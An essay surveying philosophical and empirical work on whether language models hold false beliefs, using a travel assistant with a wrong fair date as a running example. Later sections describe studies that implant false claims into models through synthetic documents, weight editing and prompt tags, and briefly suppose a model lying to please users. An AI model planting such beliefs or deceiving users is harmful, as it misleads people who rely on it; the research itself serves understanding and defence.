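If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that language models produce meaningless text, a model that outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has not stated a falsehood, because it has not stated anything. Readers can still treat the words as English and form a false belief. They can form true beliefs from other outputs in the same way, which is how Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why meaningless text is so useful.

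Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that models' internal states have content of their own but thinks that the sentences models produce are meaningful. Words belong to a public language that existed before the model, and users of that language can rely on meanings that other people established. On one theory he considers, Gareth Evans's account of names, a model can use an existing name meaningfully but can't be one of the people whose acquaintance with a thing keeps its name attached to it.

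The main obstacle is again intention. In Saul Kripke's account of how names pass from one speaker to the next, the new speaker must intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned the name from. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, because the model continues the patterns of use in its training text. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a reference. These replies work better for "Sydney" than for "bat", which has two established meanings to select between. The rest of the conversation usually determines which one applies, but Sita's case is meant to show that context can't override what a speaker intends.

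If the meaning of the model's answer about Sydney comes from public language, the answer is false in the same way as a misprint in a railway timetable. The printed time is wrong, although nothing in the paper or ink misrepresents the train. On this account, a confident error requires only a false sentence and a high confidence estimate.

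## When a false internal state counts as a belief

A false belief takes more than a false internal state. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents a half-empty tank, but few people would say it believes the tank is full. Philosophers disagree about what else a belief requires. Some point to the system's behaviour, others point to the role the state plays in its reasoning, and sceptics doubt that language models have beliefs at all.

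Suppose a town's annual book fair opens on 12 May, but a language model used as a travel assistant always gives the date as 2 May, however a customer words the question. It books trains for 1 May, counts the days left until 2 May, and tells a customer who is abroad until the 5th that she will miss the opening. If someone pastes the official programme into the conversation, the assistant corrects itself and changes the booking, but in its next conversation it gives the date as 2 May again.

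### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

For interpretationists, a system believes whatever best explains its behaviour as rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his view that any system whose behaviour this stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". We work out other people's beliefs in much the same way, by watching and listening to them rather than inspecting their brains. A thermometer doesn't count as a believer, because we can explain it better as a physical device.

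The travel assistant fits this standard well. If we suppose it believes the fair opens on 2 May, we can explain the ticket, the count of days and the advice to the customer abroad, which otherwise look like unrelated mistakes. We can also predict what it will do next, such as book a hotel for the night of 1 May. But the wrong date explains the ticket only if the assistant also wants its customers to be at the opening, so an interpretationist has to attribute the belief and the desire together.

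In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models behave coherently enough to have beliefs. They argue that models that only produce text could still qualify, because a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. Some of their best evidence comes from coding agents, which split a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and an agent may start each session with no memory of the last. Its tendencies also come from several stages of training and from its instructions, which may not give it a single set of desires.

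Goldstein and Levinstein take the problem of instability most seriously. If a small change in a question can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its behaviour as the pursuit of one goal. The travel assistant is stable when customers change the wording, but it does not keep its correction from one conversation to the next. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, a model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and its conflicting answers might be lies. That explanation needs independent support, because otherwise it could reconcile any contradictory answers with any belief. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is suggestive but not decisive.

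*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how well attributed beliefs predict what models do. It accepts that a sceptic could agree with all its results and still deny that models believe anything. Interpretationists, however, hold that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way.

### Davidson on being wrong

Donald Davidson, another leading interpretationist, asked how someone could understand a speaker without already knowing any of her language. The interpreter has to work out both what the speaker means and what she believes from the same evidence. If she says "The fair opens on 2 May", she may have the date wrong, or she may use "May" as the name of a different month. Davidson thought the interpreter can make progress only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

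Donald Davidson concluded that we can make sense of an error only against a background of mostly true beliefs. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he asks whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that the earth is a large solid body, or that it circles a hot star, it is doubtful that their belief was about the earth at all.

The travel assistant passes this test easily. It is right about the town, the trains, the order of the months and what a book fair is, so it makes sense to interpret "2 May" as a mistake about the fair. If it also put May after June and described the fair as a river, there would be little reason to think it had a view about the fair's date. A model's general accuracy therefore supports interpreting its errors as false beliefs. Davidson's argument rules out a believer that is wrong about nearly everything, but it allows any single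 belief to be wrong, however confidently it is held.

Davidson also claimed that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken. He supported this in "Rational Animals" (1982) with an argument about surprise. Someone who thinks she has a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. In his view, surprise involves noticing that an earlier belief was false, which requires a concept of belief. He inferred that creatures without language have no beliefs. Many philosophers take this conclusion as a reason to reject the argument, since a dog that waits at the wrong door seems to be mistaken without a concept of a mistake.

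The assistant can explain what a mistake is, and after reading the programme it calls its own date a mistake. A sceptic will say this shows only that it can produce suitable text. Davidson would probably have wanted more, because he thought the idea of objective truth comes from speakers responding to each other and to the same things in a shared world.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having certain tendencies to act and react. In Robert Stalnaker's version, a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. The assistant's bookings fit this definition because a train on 1 May would get customers to the fair in time if the fair opened on 2 May.

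Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who acts, thinks and feels as extraverts do, whatever happens in the brain to produce this. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so, avoid wearing them, recoil from them in shops and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because these tendencies are on the surface, unlike the architecture that produces them.

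His best argument is practical. We want to know what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer. Suppose we met aliens who matched us in all these respects but had a very different internal architecture, and we said they had "schmeliefs" instead of beliefs. We would soon want a word for what beliefs and schmeliefs have in common, and that word would be more useful than "belief" or "schmelief".

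Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the relevant reactions, so he would consider a system without any an in-between case at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel expects disputes about machine consciousness to last a long time, and he proposes the term "belief*" for belief without the conscious part. A language model believes* a proposition if it consistently asserts the proposition when asked, relies on it where relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These habits must also be fairly stable unless there is evidence against the proposition in the model's input.

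By this standard, the chatbots he tried in March 2025 had few beliefs* outside common knowledge. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and said iron's atomic number was 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded the answer was cobalt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the standard is now more useful than the result.

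Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. Psychologists use a similar test to find out whether young children understand false beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks people will naturally say the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and that few will bother to add the asterisk.

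The travel assistant believes* that the fair opens on 2 May, at least within a conversation. It went back to that date in a later conversation after seeing the programme, which counts against attributing the belief if both conversations belong to the same believer. But Schwitzgebel requires only that an attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand, and this one is good enough for predicting tomorrow's bookings.

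### Belief as a stored state with a role

If the assistant took its replies about the fair from a huge list, with a separate entry for every question and booking request, it would behave in the same way. But no single internal state would produce both the ticket and the advice. Representationalists think this matters because they take a belief to be an internal representation that guides inference and action, and behaviour to be only evidence of it.

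Jerry Fodor required three things of beliefs and desires. A belief must be true or false, and a desire satisfied or unsatisfied. Both must cause things to happen, and the ordinary generalisations about them must mostly hold. One such generalisation is that people who want to be somewhere on time, and believe a certain train will get them there, tend to take that train. On this account, one belief can affect many different actions because they all draw on the same stored state.

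A researcher could adapt the grammar test described earlier by changing the assistant's internal state for the fair's date from 2 May to 12 May. If the answer, the count of days and the booking all changed with it, the assistant would have something much like a belief in Fodor's sense. If only the answer changed, the errors in the count and the booking would have other causes. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. They note that a belief may also require the system to distinguish what it takes to be true from what it merely represents, such as a date in a novel. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed criteria for testing this.

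Some systems store what they have learned as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents, programs that add written memories and plans to a language model. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Its program passed that goal to the model along with relevant memories, and the agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

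If a file like this contained the sentence "The fair opens on 2 May", the sentence would be false and would help to cause the bookings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents satisfy Fodor's conditions and that their language of thought is English. But a paper diary can contain the same sentence without believing it, so the case for belief still depends on whether the program and the model use the sentence in a way that is enough like human reasoning. Philosophers who define belief by the detailed workings of human psychology may say that they don't.

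### Shanahan's doubts about bare models

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. He says, "I think it's Burundi." She then asks a program built on a language model and gets the same answer. Shanahan thinks the word "knew" means less when applied to the program than to Bob, though it would be natural to say that both knew the answer. Bob can look at a map, ask someone else or argue the point, and change his mind as a result.

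Shanahan calls the language model at the core of the program a bare-bones model. Such a model might be said to know that "Burundi" often follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't knowledge of geography, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowledge about twinkling. An encyclopedia also contains the information about Burundi without believing it. In Shanahan's view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world.

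A network might develop something like beliefs in order to predict text well. Shanahan answers that whatever mechanism it develops, a bare model has nothing outside the text to check its words against. This is a good reason to doubt that the model can test its beliefs, but perhaps not to doubt that it has any. A prisoner in a dark cell can't check much either, but she keeps her beliefs about the world outside. Shanahan could say that she acquired them by dealing with that world, which a bare model never did.

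Many readers of *Talking About Large Language Models* got the impression that Shanahan thought machines could not have beliefs. He rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). His point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities. A simple chatbot can't look at a pot to check whether it is full of water. A system that can see images, fetch web pages or move a robot's arm is more like the creatures people developed the word to describe.

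On this account, the bare model inside the travel assistant has no belief about the fair. The case for a belief is stronger for the assistant as a whole, because it acts on the date and can correct it within a conversation. The case would be stronger still if the assistant could look up the fair's website when a customer doubted the date.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars from bullshitters. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Some critics call language models bullshitters because their training rewards plausible text. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha only partly accepts the comparison. A human bullshitter understands what truth is and could respect it, but in Mácha's view a model has no concept of truth and so can't disregard it.

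The comparison fits some errors better than others. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, as one might expect from a speaker who just needs something to say. The travel assistant gives the same date every time and spends its customers' money based on that date, so its behaviour gives no sign of indifference to the truth. Companies also train many models with rewards for correct answers, although that doesn't prove that a model cares about truth. Even a speaker who is indifferent to the truth of what they say can have beliefs, just as a salesman who talks bullshit about a car still has beliefs about it.

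Mácha also has an argument that would rule out beliefs in language models altogether. Only propositions can be true or false, but language models represent tokens, and their design includes no place to store a proposition along with whether it is true. He cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the model then became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model stored each fact separately, correcting one should not have affected the other. On this view, the travel assistant has no false belief about the fair, because it has no attitude toward any proposition.

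The experiment is good evidence that models don't store facts in separate slots. It is weaker evidence that they have no propositions, because a network could store many propositions in overlapping patterns. Human brains may do the same, and we still say that people have beliefs. An interpretationist or a dispositionalist would not require separate slots for belief. Chalmers suggests looking for propositions in a network's middle layers. Mácha considers those layers unsuitable because he thinks they are a product of later training and editing, but pretraining shapes them too.

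### A character that believes

A language model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when a user asks it to speak as Aristotle, that the Sun orbits the Earth. If both statements expressed the model's beliefs, it would contradict itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a neater description, in which the model plays characters and the beliefs are theirs. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung) explains the idea with Hamlet, who kills Polonius because he mistakes him for Claudius. The audience can say that Hamlet made this mistake without thinking that the actor did.

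The travel assistant would then also be a character, one that believes the fair opens on 2 May even though the model playing it does not. This lets people predict the assistant's behaviour in everyday terms without deciding whether a neural network has a mind.

An actor, however, stops playing the character when the play ends. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a state that passes the interpretationist's test, whether or not it is a real belief. According to Berger and Dung, he holds that a model that never drops a character has that character's quasi-beliefs and isn't just playing it, because calling its behaviour role-play would no longer improve any prediction. An assistant that buys real tickets is also less like an actor. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan says of assistants that make purchases and send emails that "there is little to distinguish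 role play from authenticity" in this narrow context.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through the luminiferous aether. They used a probe trained on true and false statements to measure whether the model internally represented these claims as true, on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

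When the researchers trained the model on 300 answers in character, it played the part convincingly, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.05. The model maintained the false claim 14 per cent of the time when a user replied that many experts disagreed. After a more thorough method, which also trained it on the character's reflections about itself, the reading rose by 0.12 and the model did so 62 per cent of the time. The largest rise, 0.28, was for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, and followed a different kind of training that makes a model malicious in general.

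Whether a character's beliefs are also the model's may therefore depend on how the model came to play the character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might measure something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Berger and Dung argue more generally that a model that is very good at playing a believer will behave like one, and may also represent the character's beliefs internally much as it would represent its own. Until supporters of the role-play view specify what they would expect to find if it were wrong, neither behavioral nor internal evidence can do much to refute it.

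### Degrees of belief

The assistant may be more or less sure of its date, which raises the question of whether a model can have a credence. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is 75 per cent confident of something, they generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have such credences, though nobody has shown that they do. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may fail to track them.

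Two observations support the claim about meaning. Researchers attribute to models confidence in propositions about films or geography, so statements about a model's confidence do not seem to be only about the probabilities of tokens. Many researchers also say that they want models to be honest about their uncertainty, and some warn that a model could achieve good calibration just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model could have a confidence of its own to report, so the statements do not seem to refer to just any useful number a model can produce.

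Economists often use "credence" in another sense, for a number worked out from someone's choices. Suppose the assistant can buy a ticket for £50 or a refundable one for £60, and that it would learn the fair's real date in time to return the ticket. If its credence in 2 May is $q$, the refundable ticket has an expected cost of $60q$, so the cheaper one is the better choice only if

$$50 < 60q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.83$$

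An assistant that buys the cheaper ticket therefore acts as if its credence were above 0.83, assuming that its goal is to save money. Keeling and Street think that researchers usually mean a real mental state when they attribute confidence to a model, because their evidence is the model's stated confidence and how often it repeats an answer, not its choices. The betting experiments described earlier suggest that a model's choices can be inconsistent with its stated confidence.

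The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain their abilities. A model can find its way around a simulated building by text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, though it might instead rely on patterns in language. Probes can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this would also happen if the model had desires that tended to match the facts. Even if a state is like a belief, it may not come in degrees, as credences do.

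A model's stated confidence varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging the statements would measure the model's credence only if they centre on it, and nobody has shown that they do. Repeated answers have the same problem, and they also depend on the user's settings. Under a common setting called top-p, the program picks only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their total probability to pass a threshold. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the model will answer "Yes" every time.

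Token probabilities need a rule to connect them with a proposition. Suppose someone asks the assistant whether the fair opens on 2 May, and the next token has these probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Correct" | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "No" | 0.05 |
| All others, such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.60, but "Correct" means the same here. Adding the two gives 0.75. As with the letters in multiple-choice questions, one could then leave out irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" and divide by the total for the tokens that affirm or deny the proposition:

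$$\text{credence} = \frac{\text{affirming tokens}}{\text{affirming tokens} + \text{denying tokens}} = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.05} = 0.94$$

This leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of "Probably" with a 60 per cent chance of "Yes" in a single credence. Any rule would also have to specify the wording of the question, because rephrasing it can change the probabilities. If near-certainty starts at 0.95, as in the earlier examples, the assistant isn't near-certain by any of these rules, even though it gives the same date every time.

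### Which thing would be the believer

If the assistant has a false belief about the fair, something must hold that belief. The company may be running thousands of conversations on one set of weights, the numbers fixed in training. In one conversation, a customer has pasted in the programme and the assistant now says 12 May, while in the others it still says 2 May.

The assistant keeps giving the wrong date because it is stored in the weights, which makes them a natural candidate for the belief. But the weights do nothing until a program runs them, and a customer's correction doesn't change them. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from the text of a conversation while its weights stay fixed. If Helton is right, the weights might hold a representation that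 guides the assistant without being a belief, and beliefs could exist only in the activity of a running model.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates for what a user is talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation. The hardware is a poor choice, because one machine can serve many customers and different machines can handle successive messages from the same customer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. On that view, the customer with the programme has corrected one quasi-believer, and the next customer meets another with the same error. Congdon thinks that the search for a physical location is fruitless and that philosophers will eventually have to decide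 whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

A persona, a character the model plays, can appear in many conversations, so it could hold a belief for longer than any one of them. Attributing the belief to a persona fits the aether example, where the model affirms the aether when playing Darwin and denies it otherwise. It fits the book fair example less well if the model also gives 2 May when it writes as a news reporter or a rival travel agent. The reporter and the rival agent have no reason to share the assistant's mistake, so the mistake more likely comes from the weights.

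Now suppose the assistant is a language agent and the wrong date is in its memory file. If the company replaced the language model with a newer one whose training data didn't mention the fair, the assistant would still book trains for 1 May. The believer would then have to be the whole system of model, program and file, and someone could remove the false belief by deleting a line of text.

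## Testing whether a model believes what it says

A travel assistant that always gives 2 May as the opening date of a book fair might believe that date or might only repeat it. To find out which, researchers check whether one degree of belief can explain many of a model's answers, and whether the model acts on its stated confidence. They also train false facts into models to see how far these spread, and look for signs of belief in the models' internal activity. Strong recent models behave much as if they had stable degrees of belief, but attempts to read beliefs directly from a network have been less reliable.

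### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside the network, because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on models. An experimenter can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the event they pick happens. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change all of a model's internal activity, which nobody can do with a brain.

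One proposal sets out four criteria for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the facts | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It treats rewordings alike and respects words such as "not" and "and" | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
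| Uniformity | One method of reading it works on every subject | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on it when working out what to write | Researchers switch it from true to false and the answers stay the same |

No criterion is enough alone. A state could be perfectly coherent, for example, and still track only what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Coherence is still useful because researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state can't mark "even" and "odd" both as true.

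Use is the hardest to test because what a believer does also depends on its goals. For example, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, but the two will say different things. The best evidence so far comes from simple cases. Marks and Tegmark altered the activity that seemed to mark a statement as true and checked whether the model became less likely to call the statement true. They also found some evidence against uniformity, because the pattern that marked truth differed between plain and negated statements about cities.

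### How an accuracy requirement can allow for false beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on suitable subjects, so their test can still find false beliefs on others. As with Davidson's principle of charity, they start with what the believer is almost certainly right about, such as whether it is raining, and only then look for errors.

Researchers could test the travel assistant in the same way. They would find a state in the model that separates true statements from false ones about capitals and calendars, then use it to classify "The fair opens on 2 May". If the sentence were classified as true, that would be evidence of a false belief, provided that the method also works for statements about book fairs.

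A single reading of what a model believes would be weak evidence of a false belief, because false beliefs are rare. Suppose a model believes 20 out of 1,000 false statements, and the reading correctly identifies what the model believes 95 per cent of the time. It will flag 19 of the 20, but it will also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Only 28 per cent of the flagged statements would be false beliefs. Researchers would also need to check whether the model draws conclusions from a flagged statement and acts on it before calling it a false belief.

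Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. Whoever controls a model's training text could fill it with falsehoods, and a model that learned them would be wrong without having reasoned badly. They kept accuracy because truth is much easier to check than reasonableness, and because true beliefs would explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. They concede that reasonableness may be the better standard for a model trained on specially written text, since requiring accuracy would mean that a thoroughly misinformed model counts as having no beliefs.

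### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could predict many different responses, without examining the model's internals. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, a model read a patient's record and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

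Each model gave 16 responses to every case. Three were probability estimates, one numerical and two on coarser scales. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to vote a player out. Most of these came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt told the model to say yes if the probability was at least a third, another said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the last offered a bet that gained 2 points if the event was real and lost 1 if it wasn't. If the model's credence is $q$, the bet's expected gain is $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$, which is positive only if $q$ is above a third, so all three prompts should get the same answer.

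The researchers assumed that each model had one hidden degree of belief $z$ about each case. The chance that it says yes to prompt $j$ is then

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = a_j + b_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe the prompt and are the same for every case. Because $b_j$ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. For example, with $a_j = 2.08$ and $b_j = 3$, the model answers yes 11 per cent of the time when $z$ is 0.2, 50 per cent when $z$ is 1/3, and 89 per cent when $z$ is 0.5. The numerical probability that the model outputs sets the scale for $z$.

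After fitting these numbers on some of the cases, the researchers estimated $z$ for new cases from a model's three probability estimates and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating $z$ from the decisions to predict the probability estimates. They scored the predictions by concordance, a version of the AUROC that also works for responses with more than two values. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains for the most capable models. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

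A simple medical formula that adds up a patient's risk factors would also rank patients consistently, and few people would say that it believes anything. But such a formula couldn't work out from their wording that a bet and a cost comparison call for the same decision. Part of the concordance may come from all 16 prompts describing the same patient. In a stricter test, the researchers predicted decisions in a domain and a type of prompt left out of the fitting, and the predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models.

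This method does not require $z$ to be right. Suppose a model's $z$ for a healthy patient is 0.97, and it votes for the kidney test and accepts the bets accordingly. It then acts in every measured way as if it falsely believed that the patient was ill, which gives an interpretationist good reason to attribute that false belief to it.

### Bets against a model's own figures

Pal and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from the betting experiment described earlier, in which no model bet on the side favoured by its confidence more than 79 per cent of the time. The bets concerned 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each prompt gave a market price for the event and told the model to maximise its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its money. For the logarithm, the best share of one's money to bet on Yes, with a credence of $p$ and a price of $m$, is

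$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

At a price of 0.454, someone with a credence of 0.554 should bet 18.3 per cent of their bankroll on Yes. Someone with a credence below 0.454 should bet on No.

The researchers also tested whether confidence affects behaviour in two more ordinary situations. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

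In the other test, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and the researchers measured whether it kept the answers it was surest of. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it kept answers more often at each higher level of confidence. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini scored −0.17, so it was slightly more likely to give up the answers it was more confident in.

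Well-calibrated models didn't reliably act consistently. In the bets based on token probabilities, better-calibrated models tended to be less consistent, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two goals. Seven models are too few to show that calibration reduces consistency, but the results are a reason to measure consistency separately.

Pal and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence. Sampling agreement and stated confidence were about equally well calibrated, but sampling predicted behaviour better, with an average consistency of 0.61 compared with 0.36. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they used sampling only when users challenged an answer, which may be an easier test, and stated confidence only for the bets and the search tool.

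### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the models they tested. Pal and colleagues' strongest were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Smolin and Wilder included GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models in the later study had problems like those in the earlier one. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision worded differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

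The studies also use different standards. Smolin and Wilder's main test estimates each prompt's threshold from the model's own behaviour, so a model that is always too cautious about bets can still score well. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best possible one, so consistently departing from it counts against the model. This difference may explain why a weak model looks better in one study than in the other, but it can't fully explain the strong models' success, because they also did well when the thresholds came from the instructions.

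A small change in a model's estimate can also reverse its bet. If the market price is 45 and the model's estimate falls from 48 per cent to 43, a bet on Yes becomes a bet on No. The same change hardly matters when the task is to rank hundreds of patients whose risks range from very low to very high. Seeing the market price may make reversals more likely, because a sensible forecaster moves its estimate towards the price, where a smaller change is enough to reverse the bet.

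Random variation could at worst reduce the match between bets and confidence to about half, though, and several models did worse than that. Their bets were also stable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two goals, so the bets must have depended on something other than the confidence the researchers measured. The prompt may partly explain this. The coin-toss prompt included one example of a bet on Yes and one on No, but the published prompt for a real event includes only an example of a bet on Yes.

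Some models may also have bet against their stated confidence because they changed their estimate while thinking about the bet. In one version of the confidence question, models had to answer with a single letter, but they could reason before they bet. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before.

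For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, one stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined, so stated confidence is much better evidence of what those models will do than Pal and colleagues' results suggest. Giving the same models the Metaculus bets, with examples on both sides, would help show how much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the models and how much from the prompt.

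### Implanting a false belief

When a model makes an ordinary error, researchers rarely know how it learned the false claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting false claims in models. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). They measured what they call belief depth, meaning how widely a model applies the claim, how well the claim survives challenges, and whether the model's internal representation of it resembles that of real knowledge.

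They compared three ways of implanting 24 such claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was direct editing, which changes the weights that link a subject such as cake baking to a fact about it. The third was training the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the claim as true. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text to keep the model from bringing up the claim all the time.

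A model that believes the cake claim should use it even when no one asks about it. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, make a web page with a recipe, and describe safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked it to roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models trained on the documents and prompted models both usually gave answers that fit the false claims. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

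The methods differed most when the researchers challenged the claims. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. More thinking time made little difference. In one example, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

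To test whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the claims, the researchers told an untrained model to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when told to examine its own reasoning. The trained models held on to most claims under the same instruction, so their behaviour goes beyond that kind of role-play.

A related experiment shows that answers to direct questions are weak evidence that a model believes a claim. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one text did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in related tasks. A model can therefore repeat an answer consistently without connecting it to the rest of what it has learned.

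Document training worked less well for blatant falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. On a dispositional view, this is an in-between case. The model has some of the habits of a believer and lacks others, so we don't have to say simply that it believes the law or that it doesn't.

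The internal evidence also depended on how plausible a claim was. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classed most of the claims as true after either document training or a prompt. The researchers then tried a harder test on a smaller model, implanting 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes to tell the two apart and tested each probe on a claim it hadn't seen. These probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

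If a probe can distinguish an implanted claim from real knowledge, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording. The wording is also a reason for caution about the whole method. When the researchers asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. A falsehood absorbed from ordinary text would probably not stand out like this.

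### Training against the measure

Document training requires a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the tags, and then tested it on new claims. One new claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A test question might be how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

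An answer counted as a success if it fitted the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions about new claims, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model scored low largely because its answers almost always cited the prompt when they fitted the claim. On some indirect questions, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each claim, but it abandoned claims more easily when users objected.

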